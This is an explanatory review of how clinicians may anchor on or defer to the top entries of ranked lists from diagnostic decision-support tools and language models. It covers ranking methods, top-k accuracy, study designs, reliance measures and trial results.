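# Clinicians anchoring on the top suggestions of diagnostic decision support

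## How diagnostic tools produce and display ranked lists

Diagnostic decision-support systems are computer programs that take a patient's symptoms, examination findings and test results and return a list of diseases that might explain them. The first ones date from the 1960s. The best-known systems of the 1980s and 1990s were expert systems, which use medical knowledge that specialists have written in a computer-readable form. Clinicians now also use language models such as ChatGPT to generate these lists.

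In all these cases the program gives advice and a clinician makes the decision, so the effect on patients depends on how the clinician uses the list. A clinician may accept a wrong diagnosis from the top of the list, abandon a correct one already in mind, or overlook a correct one further down. Anchoring and automation bias could each explain such mistakes. Anchoring is giving an early piece of information more weight than the evidence for it warrants, and automation bias is accepting automated advice without checking it closely enough to see that it is wrong.

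A patient who is short of breath could have any of dozens of diseases. The clinician lists the plausible ones, usually in order of likelihood, and then chooses questions and tests to tell them apart. This working list is called the differential diagnosis. Its weakness is that clinicians won't test for a disease they haven't thought of.

Diagnostic tools cover a wide range of diseases and can suggest ones that a clinician has not considered. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested two expert systems, Iliad, which covered 920 diseases, and Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which covered 623. A 1994 study compared Iliad and QMR with two rivals, DXplain and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases and drew up their own lists of diagnoses. Each program suggested about two diseases per case that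 the experts found relevant but had not considered. But the programs missed more than half of the diagnoses on the experts' lists, and only 19% to 37% of their suggestions were relevant. Clinicians therefore have to sort good suggestions from bad ones, and the tool helps them do this mainly by ordering the list.

### How a tool orders the diseases

Iliad ranks diagnoses by probability. *Testing the Decision Support Tool for Responsible Pain Management* (St. Marie, Perkhounkova and colleagues, 2023) describes its approach as Bayesian, meaning that the program starts with how common each disease is and revises that figure based on the findings. Suppose that pneumonia is four times as common as pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) in a certain group of patients, and that one patient's findings are twice as likely in embolism as in pneumonia. The odds are then 4:1 multiplied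 by 1:2, or 2:1 in favour of pneumonia. In a clinic where the two diseases are equally common, the same findings would favour embolism by 2:1. Because disease rates vary from place to place, St. Marie and colleagues call this kind of ranking only a crude guide.

QMR descends from Internist-1, a program from the University of Pittsburgh, and both rank by points. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, set out the scheme in full. Each disease has a profile of findings, and each finding in the profile carries two numbers:

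- The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, expresses how strongly the finding points to the disease.
- The frequency, from 1 to 5, expresses how often patients with the disease have the finding.

A third number, the import, depends only on the finding and rates how important it is to explain that finding in any patient. The program converts all three numbers into points on steep scales. A disease gains 1 to 80 points for each finding it explains, depending on the evoking strength. It loses 1 to 30 points for each finding that it tends to cause but the patient lacks, and 2 to 40 for each finding that the patient has but the disease does not explain.

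An invented patient has fever, cough, breathlessness and a sharp pain on breathing in, but no swelling of the calf. The strengths, frequencies and imports are also invented, but the conversion into points is Internist-1's. Pneumonia has an evoking strength of 2, worth 10 points, for each of the four findings, so it scores 40. Viral pleurisy, an inflammation of the lining of the lung, has a strength of 3 for the pain (20 points) and 1 for each of the other three findings (4 points each), so it scores 32. Pulmonary embolism gets 10 points each for pain and breathlessness and 4 each for cough and fever, but loses 7 because a swollen calf has a frequency of 3 in its profile and this patient's calf is normal, so it scores 21. Pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, does not explain the cough, and pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, explains neither the cough nor the fever.

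| Rank | Disease | Findings explained | Expected finding absent | Findings unexplained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pneumonia | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | Viral pleurisy | 32 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| 3 | Pulmonary embolism | 28 | −7 | 0 | 21 |
| 4 | Pericarditis | 18 | 0 | −6 | 12 |
| 5 | Pneumothorax | 20 | 0 | −16 | 4 |

Suppose the patient in fact has an embolism. The right answer is then on the list, in third place, beneath two wrong ones.

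Internist-1 would not have concluded pneumonia in this case, because pneumonia led by only 8 points and the program requires a lead of at least 90 over the next diagnosis. It would have prompted the user for more information. A reader who sees only the order of the list cannot tell how large the lead is.

The scores are also less precise than they look. Miller and colleagues stress that the underlying numbers are judgements, which the team compiled from the literature and from expert clinicians over 15 person-years of work. Heckerman and Miller, in *Towards a Better Understanding of the INTERNIST-1 Knowledge Base*, had to run an experiment to test whether the evoking strengths behave like probabilities. The program also counts related findings separately. Bilirubin in the blood and bilirubin in the urine usually have a single cause, but the program counts both, so it gives too much weight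 to the most common explanation, and the top entry benefits most.

A language model writes its list word by word, from patterns it learned in training, rather than from a table of disease weights. Researchers shape the order through their instructions. The instructions in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) request ten diagnoses and supply numbered headings for them. Those in *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) request one to five, from most to least likely, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. *MedClarify* (2026) also defines the confidence scale in its instructions, with 0.9 or more for a disease expected to be correct, 0.6 to 0.9 for a possible one, and less for an unlikely one. On a screen, such a number looks like one of Iliad's probabilities, but the model generates it the same way it generates the disease's name, with no explicit calculation from disease rates.

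The order can also change from one run to the next. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, ran Doctorina, a commercial system built on language models, twice on 150 simulated consultations. Both runs gave a usable answer in 143 consultations, and in 17 of those the leading diagnosis was right in one run and wrong in the other. Suggestions vary much more between different models. *RareLens* (2026) describes a system for rare diseases that collected an average of 26.7 distinct candidates per case from several models, then reduced them to one short list.

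### What the clinician sees

Diagnostic tools can display the same five diseases in quite different ways. Iliad shows a ranked list with an estimated probability beside each disease, so a reader would see how narrowly pneumonia leads. QMR ranks its list using its point scales. DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital developed, adds a justification for each disease and notes which of the patient's findings would be unusual in it. It has also separated common diseases from rare ones, so pulmonary embolism might appear at the top of a separate column instead of third in a single list.

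Early versions of Isabel, a British system that began in children's medicine, grouped suggestions by body system, with the lung diseases in one place and pericarditis in another, and did not single out the most likely diagnosis overall. Its developers thought of it as a reminder system to guard against forgetting a disease, so it did not need a ranking. Recent versions put the most likely suggestions first and grade them as "more likely", "likely" or "less likely", but the grades do little to separate the leading entries. In *Cracking the code*, a comparison of Isabel with expert conferences on rare diseases, the typical first ten suggestions included four that Isabel graded "more likely", five "likely" and none "less likely".

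The lists vary in length as much as in layout. Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, reviewed 36 articles on tools from the expert-system generation and found average lists of 41 and 47 diseases for Meditel, 49 for QMR, and 13 and 30 for Isabel. Language models usually give five or ten because people ask for that many. The *MedClarify* team chose five as a number physicians can use in practice, and cited earlier work in which longer lists brought only marginal gains.

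### Top-1 and top-k accuracy

A tool's top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis comes first on its list. Top-k accuracy is the share in which it appears among the first k entries. The invented list above counts as correct for top-3 and top-5 accuracy, but not for top-1.

Many evaluations use an even looser measure, counting a hit when the correct diagnosis appears anywhere on a list of any length. A review by Riches and colleagues found a pooled rate of 70% by this measure, but a disease in fortieth place is of little use to a busy doctor. Among the reviewed studies that recorded position, one found that the correct diagnosis came first in 23% of cases and another found 28%. Rates for the top ten ranged from 44% to 78%.

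More recent work makes it possible to compare the two measures on the same cases:

- *An open access medical knowledge base*, from 2019, tested Isabel and DXplain on 117 cases.
- *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* covers GPT-4's lists for 392 published case reports.
- Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, gave OpenAI's o3 377 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.
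- *RareLens* includes results for GPT-5, both at a patient's first visit and after follow-up information came in.

The first row of the table, for an early program called RECONSIDER, comes from Riches and colleagues.

| Tool | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in first k | Correct diagnosis in places 2 to k |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECONSIDER | 28% | 68% (k = 10) | 40% |
| Isabel | 15% | 54% (k = 20) | 39% |
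| DXplain | 33% | 62% (k = 20) | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 86.7% (k = 10) | 32.1% |
| o3 | 60% | 84% (k = 10) | 24% |
| GPT-5, first visit | 57.1% | 72.3% (k = 5) | 15.2% |
| GPT-5, after follow-up | 81.0% | 91.9% (k = 5) | 10.9% |

The rows do not rank the tools, because the cases and the values of k differ. The last column, top-k minus top-1, matters more because it gives the share of cases in which the tool listed the correct diagnosis but put something else above it. At the first visit, a clinician who always adopted GPT-5's first suggestion would be right in 57.1% of cases, and one who always picked the correct diagnosis from the first five entries when it was there would be right in 72.3%. Closing that gap takes independent judgement, which a confident-looking first entry may weaken. In the remaining 27.7% of cases, the first five entries are all wrong, and only the clinician's own knowledge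 or a longer list can help.

The choice of k, the number of top suggestions counted, can decide what a study concludes. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) examines whether eight small language models could reach a set accuracy on very rare diseases. The target was out of reach for all eight by top-1 accuracy, but for only four by top-5 accuracy. One of the models nearly always named a single disease, so its top-5 score was effectively a top-1 score. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) used k as high as 25 to compare DXplain with ChatGPT and Gemini on 36 unpublished cases. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 72% of cases, ChatGPT in 64% and Gemini in 58%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Traditional AI better at diagnosis*. Those figures don't measure which tool's first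 suggestion was better.

Newer models get the leading diagnosis right more often. On the 333 tasks of *KlinikeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reached the correct diagnosis in 90.7% and GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%. Nkansah and colleagues, who work for or with Doctorina's maker, found lower top-1 accuracy in their synthetic Polish-language consultations: 78.7% for Kimi K3, 74.0% for Claude Opus 5, 70.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 57.0% for eight physicians. Their second measure resembles top-k accuracy but also credits a match with the alternatives in the reference answer. Higher top-1 accuracy leaves less room for top-k accuracy to exceed it. A tool whose first suggestion is correct in 90.7% of cases can have the correct diagnosis lower on its list in at most 9.3%.

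High scores of this kind tend to come from cases where most of the information is already available, but clinicians are most likely to consult a list earlier, when it is less accurate. When Buckley and colleagues gave o3 their cases in stages, its list included the correct diagnosis only 27% of the time after the first stage. Mass General Brigham reported in April 2026 that 21 language models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant facts, but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. The marking was strict, because full credit required every correct disease and no incorrect one.

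### Two ways to study the effect of a list

None of these accuracy figures involves a clinician. To find out what a list does to someone's judgement, researchers have used two basic designs.

In one study design, the same clinician diagnoses a case alone, sees the tool's list, and diagnoses it again. Friedman and colleagues had 216 physicians and medical students do this for nine cases each. Participants listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before consulting Iliad or QMR and in 45.4% afterwards. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* used the same design with Isabel, 76 participants and 24 simulated cases. Riches and colleagues pooled five studies of this type and found a small average improvement of about 0.15 standard deviations.

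This design is useful because it records individual changes of mind. If ten clinicians in a hundred gain the correct diagnosis after seeing the list and ten others drop it, the average stays the same, but the before-and-after record shows all twenty changes. It cannot show that the list caused them, because neither Iliad's users nor QMR's were compared with a control group, and a second look at a hard case might help or unsettle a clinician who saw no list. The design also makes every participant commit to an opinion before seeing the list, which many clinicians using a tool at work would not do.

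The second design compares separate groups, one with the list and one without, ideally assigned at random. It deals with the second-look problem and also reveals coincidental agreement. Suppose a tool puts a wrong disease first, and 30 of 100 clinicians who see the list give that disease as their answer. If 20 of 100 clinicians without the list give the same wrong answer because the findings point to it, the list accounts for 10 of the 30. A before-and-after study can subtract the clinicians who already held the wrong diagnosis, but not those who would have reached it on further thought without the list.

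Comparing separate groups doesn't show which clinicians changed their minds. In the example of ten gained and ten dropped diagnoses, a comparison of final answers would find no effect. Groups can also differ from the start. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, a 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues, combined the two designs. Clinicians first made a list unaided, and then one group used internet search while the other used AMIE, a medical language model from Google. Of the unaided lists, 37% in the search group and 29% in the AMIE group earned the top quality score, which required the correct diagnosis to be on the list. With AMIE's help, the AMIE group's figure rose to 49%. If the researchers had collected only the final lists, they would have missed the search group's higher starting score and therefore part of the gain from AMIE.

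## What counts as anchoring on a list, and what is sensible deference

A clinician who changes a diagnosis after reading a ranked list may have been misled or may have learned something, and a count of changed answers does not distinguish between the two.

The term anchoring comes from experiments without this ambiguity. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. The subjects first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65, and paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to people starting from an initial value and adjusting it too little. The initial value can also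 come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 to 8, which is 40,320. Their median estimate was 512 when the sequence started at 1 and 2,250 when it started at 8.

Doctors also anchor on irrelevant numbers. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) asked family physicians in Iowa about a breathless 32-year-old woman who might have a pulmonary embolism. Some first judged whether the chance of embolism was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90%. Their own estimates averaged 23% and 53% respectively. Telling some of them that a patient advocacy group would review their answers made no difference. The two groups nevertheless chose equally aggressive next steps, on a scale from watchful waiting to hospital admission or anticoagulant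 drugs. Studies of ranked lists usually record a named diagnosis, which is closer to a choice than to a probability, so large effects on probability estimates may not carry over to diagnoses made with such lists.

A bigger obstacle to borrowing the term "anchoring" is that the first entry on a diagnostic list holds information about the patient, so some influence is justified. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people estimated the share of UN members that were African after seeing a number from a wheel of fortune. That number held no information about the answer, so any influence it had was a mistake. Researchers studying diagnostic lists have to find out how much influence is justified before they can call the rest anchoring.

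### Anchoring and its neighbours

Automation bias, confirmation bias and premature closure can all lead to the same wrong answer as anchoring. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on automated advice in hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues' standard definition of automation bias, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They may then follow a wrong instruction, which is a commission error, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, which Mosier and colleagues call an omission error. In research on ranked lists, "omission error" is more useful as a term for a different mistake, leaving out a correct diagnosis that the tool did suggest.

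Confirmation bias, as *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* defines it, is giving too much significance to evidence for a presumed diagnosis and ignoring the evidence against it. Premature closure is stopping the search too early. Four invented doctors each overlook a pulmonary embolism, and each makes only one of these mistakes:

- Anchoring: a triage nurse guesses that the chance of embolism is 2%. The doctor orders suitable tests and takes every result into account, but raises the estimate only to 10% when the results support 50%.
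- Automation bias: software reads the chest scan as clear. The doctor accepts the reading without opening the images, where the clot is visible, and carries on looking for other causes of the breathlessness.
- Confirmation bias: the doctor suspects pneumonia after examining the patient. More tests follow, but only ones that could support pneumonia, and the doctor explains away a clear X-ray.
- Premature closure: an X-ray shows a broken rib, which does account for the pain. The doctor stops there and never asks why the patient is also short of breath.

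In real cases, anchoring is rarely easy to tell from sensible deference. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias as accepting a system's guidance and no longer looking for confirming evidence, which makes it a kind of premature closure. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. We can't tell from that figure alone how many of them skipped the tracing and how many studied it and agreed. The difference matters under the stricter definition in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, which counts following the advice as a commission error only if the clinician had contradictory information. Under that definition, a clinician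 with no reason to doubt the advice would be misinformed rather than biased, though researchers still dispute this distinction.

Anchoring and confirmation bias are just as hard to separate. In an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues, a patient's suggestion of a serious disease changed physicians' diagnoses, which the researchers interpreted as anchoring. In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, Martínez and Martínez (2026) accept the effect but point out that the suggestion also names a disease, which can prompt a one-sided search for evidence of it. Nobody recorded what the physicians suspected before they heard the suggestion, so the result fits either account.

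One proposed experiment varies whether the cue names a disease or is neutral, such as a remark that this is the 47th patient of the day, and whether physicians write down their hypotheses before or after receiving it. A control group gets no cue. Researchers would also track which tests the physicians order, because ordering tests that could only support the suggested disease points to confirmation bias.

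The baseline diagnosis is a clear improvement, but the neutral cue may not help much. The number 47 might shift a probability estimate, but it could hardly shift a diagnosis because it doesn't suggest a disease. The two biases may not be separate mechanisms. On one account that Brewer and colleagues describe, people briefly consider whether the anchor could be right, which brings supporting facts to mind and pulls the estimate towards it. If so, anchoring works through a confirmatory search. The proposal also does not vary the cue's accuracy, so it could not distinguish either bias from a sensible response to good evidence.

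### When deferring is the right policy

Suppose a clinician's own diagnosis is right in 60% of cases and the tool's first suggestion is right in 75%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the tool does equally well whether or not the clinician is right. In 100 cases, both are right in 45, only the tool in 30 (0.40 × 0.75), only the clinician in 15 (0.60 × 0.25), and neither in 10. A clinician who always defers to the tool gains 30 correct diagnoses and loses 15, so accuracy rises from 60% to 75%.

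A before-and-after study would record all 15 dropped diagnoses, and each would look like harm done by the tool, but they would not by themselves prove bias. A clinician who cannot tell the tool's good suggestions from its bad ones has no better policy than always following it. Switching to the tool's diagnosis in a random half of the disagreements would cut the dropped diagnoses to 7.5 and the gained ones to 15, for an accuracy of only 67.5%. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, state the general rule that when errors are random and undetectable, the best policy is to always follow whichever party is better on average.

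The table varies the example. The first two columns give each party's accuracy, and the others count cases out of 100.

| Situation | Clinician | Tool | Both right | Gained by always deferring | Dropped by always deferring | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 60% | 75% | 45 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Correlated errors | 60% | 75% | 55 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Hard for the tool only | 60% | 40% | 24 | 16 | 36 | 24 |
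| Hard for both | 30% | 40% | 12 | 28 | 18 | 42 |

Errors are likely to be correlated in practice, because the clinician and the tool work from many of the same findings, and a misleading finding can affect both. The net gain from deferring stays at 15, because it is the difference between the two accuracies, but the clinician has less to contribute. Someone who always knew which party to believe would be right in 90% of cases with independent errors and 80% with correlated ones. Agreement also becomes less reassuring. A diagnosis that both parties give is right in 45 of 55 cases (82%) in the first row but in 55 of 75 (73%) in the second, slightly below the tool's own accuracy. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people are especially confident in predictions from overlapping sources, although independent sources would allow more accurate ones.

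If a tool is right in only 40% of hard cases and a clinician is right in 60% of them, the clinician should not defer to it. Assuming their errors are independent, always deferring would lose 36 correct diagnoses per 100 cases and gain 16. A clinician who is right in only 30% of the same cases would do better to defer, even though the tool is poor. Whether deference is sensible depends on how the clinician and the tool compare on that kind of case, which an average accuracy figure can hide.

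A clinician who can recognise the tool's weak spots does better than one who always or never defers to it. If the tool is 75% accurate overall but only 40% accurate in one case out of five, while the clinician's accuracy stays at 60%, deferring in all but those hard cases would give 79%. Schemmer and colleagues call errors with a recognisable pattern "systematic", and these errors make case-by-case judgement worthwhile.

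### Adoption and resistance rates

Schemmer and colleagues measure this judgement with two rates, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, or more plainly the adoption rate and the resistance rate. The adoption rate is how often the clinician switches to the tool's answer when the clinician was wrong at first and the tool was right. The resistance rate is how often the clinician keeps the original answer when it was right and the tool was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls the corresponding failures incorrect self-reliance, when the clinician keeps a wrong answer, and over-reliance, when the clinician gives up a right one.

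Both rates require a first answer, recorded before the clinician sees the tool's. Without one, a final diagnosis that matches the tool could be coincidental agreement. Schemmer and colleagues also leave out cases in which the clinician and the tool agreed from the start, since nobody can tell whom the clinician was relying on. In the independent-errors example, different habits produce these results:

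| Behaviour | Adoption rate | Resistance rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind deference | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Stubbornness | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Switching at random half the time | 50% | 50% | 67.5% |
| Good but imperfect calibration | 90% | 50% | 79.5% |
| Perfect judgement | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Adding the two rates is a quick test of judgement. Anyone who switches equally often whether the tool is right or wrong gets a total of 100%, however trusting or stubborn they are. A higher total means the person can, to some extent, tell good suggestions from bad.

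Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, shows why this is worth doing. Participants who got advice without explanations had an adoption rate of 29.6% and a resistance rate of 71.9%. These add up to 101.5%, about what indiscriminate switching would produce, but Schemmer and colleagues took the high resistance as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice and the low adoption as under-reliance. Participants' reluctance to follow the advice was reasonable, because their own first answers were right 55.5% of the time, while the advice was right only half the time because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of the program's successes and failures.

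*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI that was right in 75% of trials. People using one interface followed 67.8% of its correct advice and overrode 43.8% of its incorrect advice. People using another followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. Adding the two rates gives a similar sum to the one above, except that it covers all trials rather than only those with an initial disagreement. The sum is nearly the same for both interfaces, at 111.6% and 112.8%. The second interface made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at spotting its mistakes. They still made more correct decisions because the AI was usually right.

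Adoption and resistance rates alone cannot always distinguish automation bias from sensible deference. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, write that automation bias would produce high adoption with resistance near zero, whereas their physicians scored about 64% on both. But high adoption and near-zero resistance would also result from the best policy available to a clinician who knows that the tool is more accurate and cannot detect its errors.

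Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, address this problem by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They reject the usual definitions, summarised in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), by which accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. These definitions are flawed because, for the clinician who switches at random half the time, all 7.5 dropped diagnoses count as over-reliance, even though following the tool more often would have raised that clinician's accuracy.

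Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability of choosing the tool's answer when it differs from one's own, and over-reliance as relying on the tool more than an ideal decision-maker would. They split the lost accuracy into two parts. Suppose the patients' findings are enough to show who is right in every disagreement, so that the ideal score is 90%. The random switcher scores 67.5%, which is 22.5 points lower. An ideal decision-maker who had to switch equally often would switch only when the tool is right, and would score 82.5%. The random switcher therefore loses 7.5 points by following the tool too rarely and 15 by following it in the wrong cases.

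Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment with law-school admission questions. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their scores only a little. They lost more by accepting advice on the wrong questions. The method's weak point is the ideal score, which researchers can easily set too high when there are few cases and each is unlike the others. They then credit the ideal decision-maker with answers that nobody could have worked out, which exaggerates the human shortfall. Guo and colleagues checked their conclusions against a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together.

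### What would establish anchoring on rank

Following a tool too much is not the same as anchoring on rank. Anchoring on rank means that the same suggestion has more influence when it is placed first, and that the extra influence goes beyond what the tool's stated or known accuracy justifies. A study has to establish five things:

1. Only the position changed. For the same patient, the same disease came first for some clinicians and lower for others, at random, with identical companions, probabilities and explanations.
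2. Clinicians moved further towards the disease when it came first.
3. They had read the lower entries too.
4. They knew how often the tool's first and lower entries are correct, either because the researchers told them or from experience.
5. They moved further than this knowledge justified.

The fifth is difficult because rank is usually good evidence. In the *RareLens* results for first visits, GPT-5's top suggestion was correct 15 times as often as the average suggestion ranked second to fifth. A clinician who knew nothing else should consider the top suggestion that much more likely.

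Suppose a clinician thinks pneumonia and embolism are equally likely, and knows that the tool ranks the correct one higher in three out of four such cases. The clinician's estimate for embolism should become 75% if the tool ranks it above pneumonia and 25% if below. That 50-point swing is reasonable. If clinicians' estimates average 85% and 15% instead, the swing is 70 points, and the additional 20 could be anchoring. The reasonable swing is smaller if the tool relied on findings the clinician had already taken into account. Final diagnoses alone would not reveal the excess, because an undecided clinician would choose whichever diagnosis ranked higher whether the swing was 50 points or 70.

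Researchers could avoid this calculation by telling clinicians that the entries are in random order. The top position would then give no information about which diagnosis is correct, so any influence it had on clinicians would be unwarranted.

Fingerprint examiners, who get ranked lists of candidate prints from automated search systems, have already taken part in something close to a rank test. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, included thousands of such lists in the normal casework of 23 examiners and moved the matching print to the top, near the top, near the bottom or to the very bottom. The matching print's position affected the examiners' decisions, especially when they spent little time on a comparison, but its score did not. Wrong choices came more often from the top of the list, even when the true match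 was further down. This is good evidence that position matters, but it does not show that the examiners gave position too much weight, because in ordinary searches most matches do appear first. Still, an examiner can compare each print directly, so a wrong choice from the top is harder to excuse than a doctor's wrong choice between two diseases that fit the findings equally well.

In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) show how to measure how informative a cue is in practice. They studied 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. In 4.1% of visits, the reason recorded at triage mentioned heart failure. After adjustment for other differences, doctors tested 8.8% of these patients for pulmonary embolism, compared with 13.4% of the rest. If the mention of heart failure had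 signalled a lower risk, fewer of these patients should have been found to have an embolism within 30 days, but the rates were 1.2% for them and 1.1% for the rest. Given the margin of error, their risk could have been about a fifth lower, but they were tested a third less often. Ly and colleagues acknowledge that heart failure was not mentioned at random, since the nurse may have known the patient, or the patient may have blamed heart failure when talking to the doctor as well.

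A wrong diagnosis that matches the first entry on a list can have many causes besides anchoring, and different comparisons would expose them.

| Rival explanation | How a study could check it |
|---|---|
| The clinician would have given that answer anyway | Include a group that sees no list |
| The disease is common or fits the findings well, so it would attract clinicians from any position | Put the same disease lower on the list |
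| The probability or explanation beside the entry was persuasive | Remove it, or keep it the same in every position |
| The clinician ran out of time and never read the rest | Track reading, or test recall of the lower entries |
| The clinician sensibly deferred to a more accurate tool | State the tool's accuracy and vary it between groups |
| The clinician did not know enough to see that the suggestion was wrong | Test that knowledge separately |
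| The suggestion prompted a one-sided search for evidence | Record which tests the clinician orders |

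## How often clinicians adopt the tool's leading suggestion

A diagnosis that matches the tool's top suggestion counts as adoption only if the clinician would not have reached it without the tool. To estimate adoption, researchers can measure how often clinicians who don't see the tool's list match its top suggestion on the same cases, then subtract that rate from the match rate of clinicians who do see it.

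In the earlier example, 30 of every 100 clinicians who saw a wrong suggestion matched it, compared with 20 of every 100 who did not see it, so the excess is 10 points. The size of the excess depends partly on how many clinicians would have agreed anyway, because they had no answer to change. Here that was 20, so 10 of the other 80, or 12.5%, switched to the suggestion. In general, if *m* is the match rate with the suggestion visible and *c* is the rate of coincidental agreement, the excess is *m* − *c* and the share of the remaining clinicians who switched is (*m* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). Both are net figures, because each clinician who switched away from the suggestion after seeing it offsets one who switched to it.

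### Matches with a ten-item list

Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, tested a system in which patients answer questions on a computer before the consultation. The system turns the answers into a written history and a ranked list of ten possible diagnoses. Twenty-two physicians at a Japanese university hospital read 16 such histories, all from real patients admitted to a community hospital within a day of their visit. The physicians had two minutes per case and could write down up to three diagnoses, with the most likely first. Eleven physicians, chosen at random, also saw the tool's list. The researchers picked the cases so that the list contained the correct diagnosis in half of them.

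The list made almost no difference to accuracy. Physicians who saw it included the correct diagnosis in 57.4% of their answers (101 of 176), compared with 56.3% (99 of 176) for those who did not. Because there were so few physicians, the true effect could range from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of 12.

That near-tie may reflect two opposite effects. When the list contained the correct diagnosis, physicians who saw it were right in 74 of 88 answers, compared with 65 of 88 in the other group. (The article prints 64, but its totals require 65.) When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, physicians who saw it were right in 27 of 88 answers, compared with 34 of 88. The gain of 10 percentage points and the loss of 8 were not statistically significant, but they are what one would expect if physicians took some of their answers from the list. They nearly cancelled out because the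 researchers had arranged for the list to contain the correct diagnosis in half the cases. With the same two effects, a list that contained it in three quarters of cases would have raised accuracy by about 6 points.

Harada and colleagues also counted commission errors, which they defined as answers in which every diagnosis was wrong and came from the list. They found 26 among the 176 answers (14.8%), about a third of the wrong answers in that group. This definition excludes answers that combine two of the tool's wrong suggestions with one wrong idea of the physician's own. It also includes answers that matched the list by coincidence, which must sometimes have happened even among physicians without the list. Harada and colleagues did not report how often it did, so 14.8% is not the rate at which physicians adopted the tool's suggestions.

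Physicians who saw the list left out a correct diagnosis that was on it in 14 of 88 answers (15.9%), while physicians who never saw the list left out the same diagnoses in 23 of 88 (26.1%). If anything, the list reduced these omission errors. Without the unaided group for comparison, the 15.9% could look like a failure to use good advice.

Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) compared the two groups' matches directly in a second paper on the same trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*. They checked all 975 diagnoses the physicians wrote down against the tool's list of ten. The last column of the table applies the formula above to their counts.

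| Physicians' diagnoses | On the list, list seen | On the list, list not seen | Excess (points) | Share won over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.2% | 55.1% | 15.2 | 34% |
| Physician's first | 80.1% | 69.9% | 10.2 | 34% |
| Physician's second | 67.1% | 49.4% | 17.6 | 35% |
| Physician's third | 61.7% | 43.1% | 18.6 | 33% |
| Cases with the correct diagnosis on the list | 84.1% | 70.9% | 13.3 | 46% |
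| Cases without it | 56.1% | 39.9% | 16.2 | 27% |

More than half of the diagnoses made by physicians who never saw the list were on it anyway. Without that comparison, a reader could attribute the full 70.2% to the tool and overstate its influence more than fourfold.

First, second and third in the table refer to the physician's order, not the tool's. A physician's first diagnosis counts as a match whether the tool ranked that disease first or tenth, so the 80.1% is not the rate at which physicians adopted the leading suggestion. The excess is larger for second and third diagnoses, but fewer of those would have matched without the list, which left more room for it to have an effect. After the formula adjusts for this, about a third of the diagnoses that would not otherwise have matched did so because of the list, in every position. The larger excess therefore does not by itself show that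 physicians make up their own minds about the main diagnosis and use the list for the others.

Harada and colleagues conclude that the list affected at least 15% of the physicians' diagnoses. "At least" is justified because a physician who switched from the tool's sixth suggestion to its first would match the list either way, so the measure would miss the change. The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval of 8.9 to 21.4 percentage points implies, because the calculation treats the 975 diagnoses as independent although they came from only 22 physicians, and because the researchers chose this outcome after the trial.

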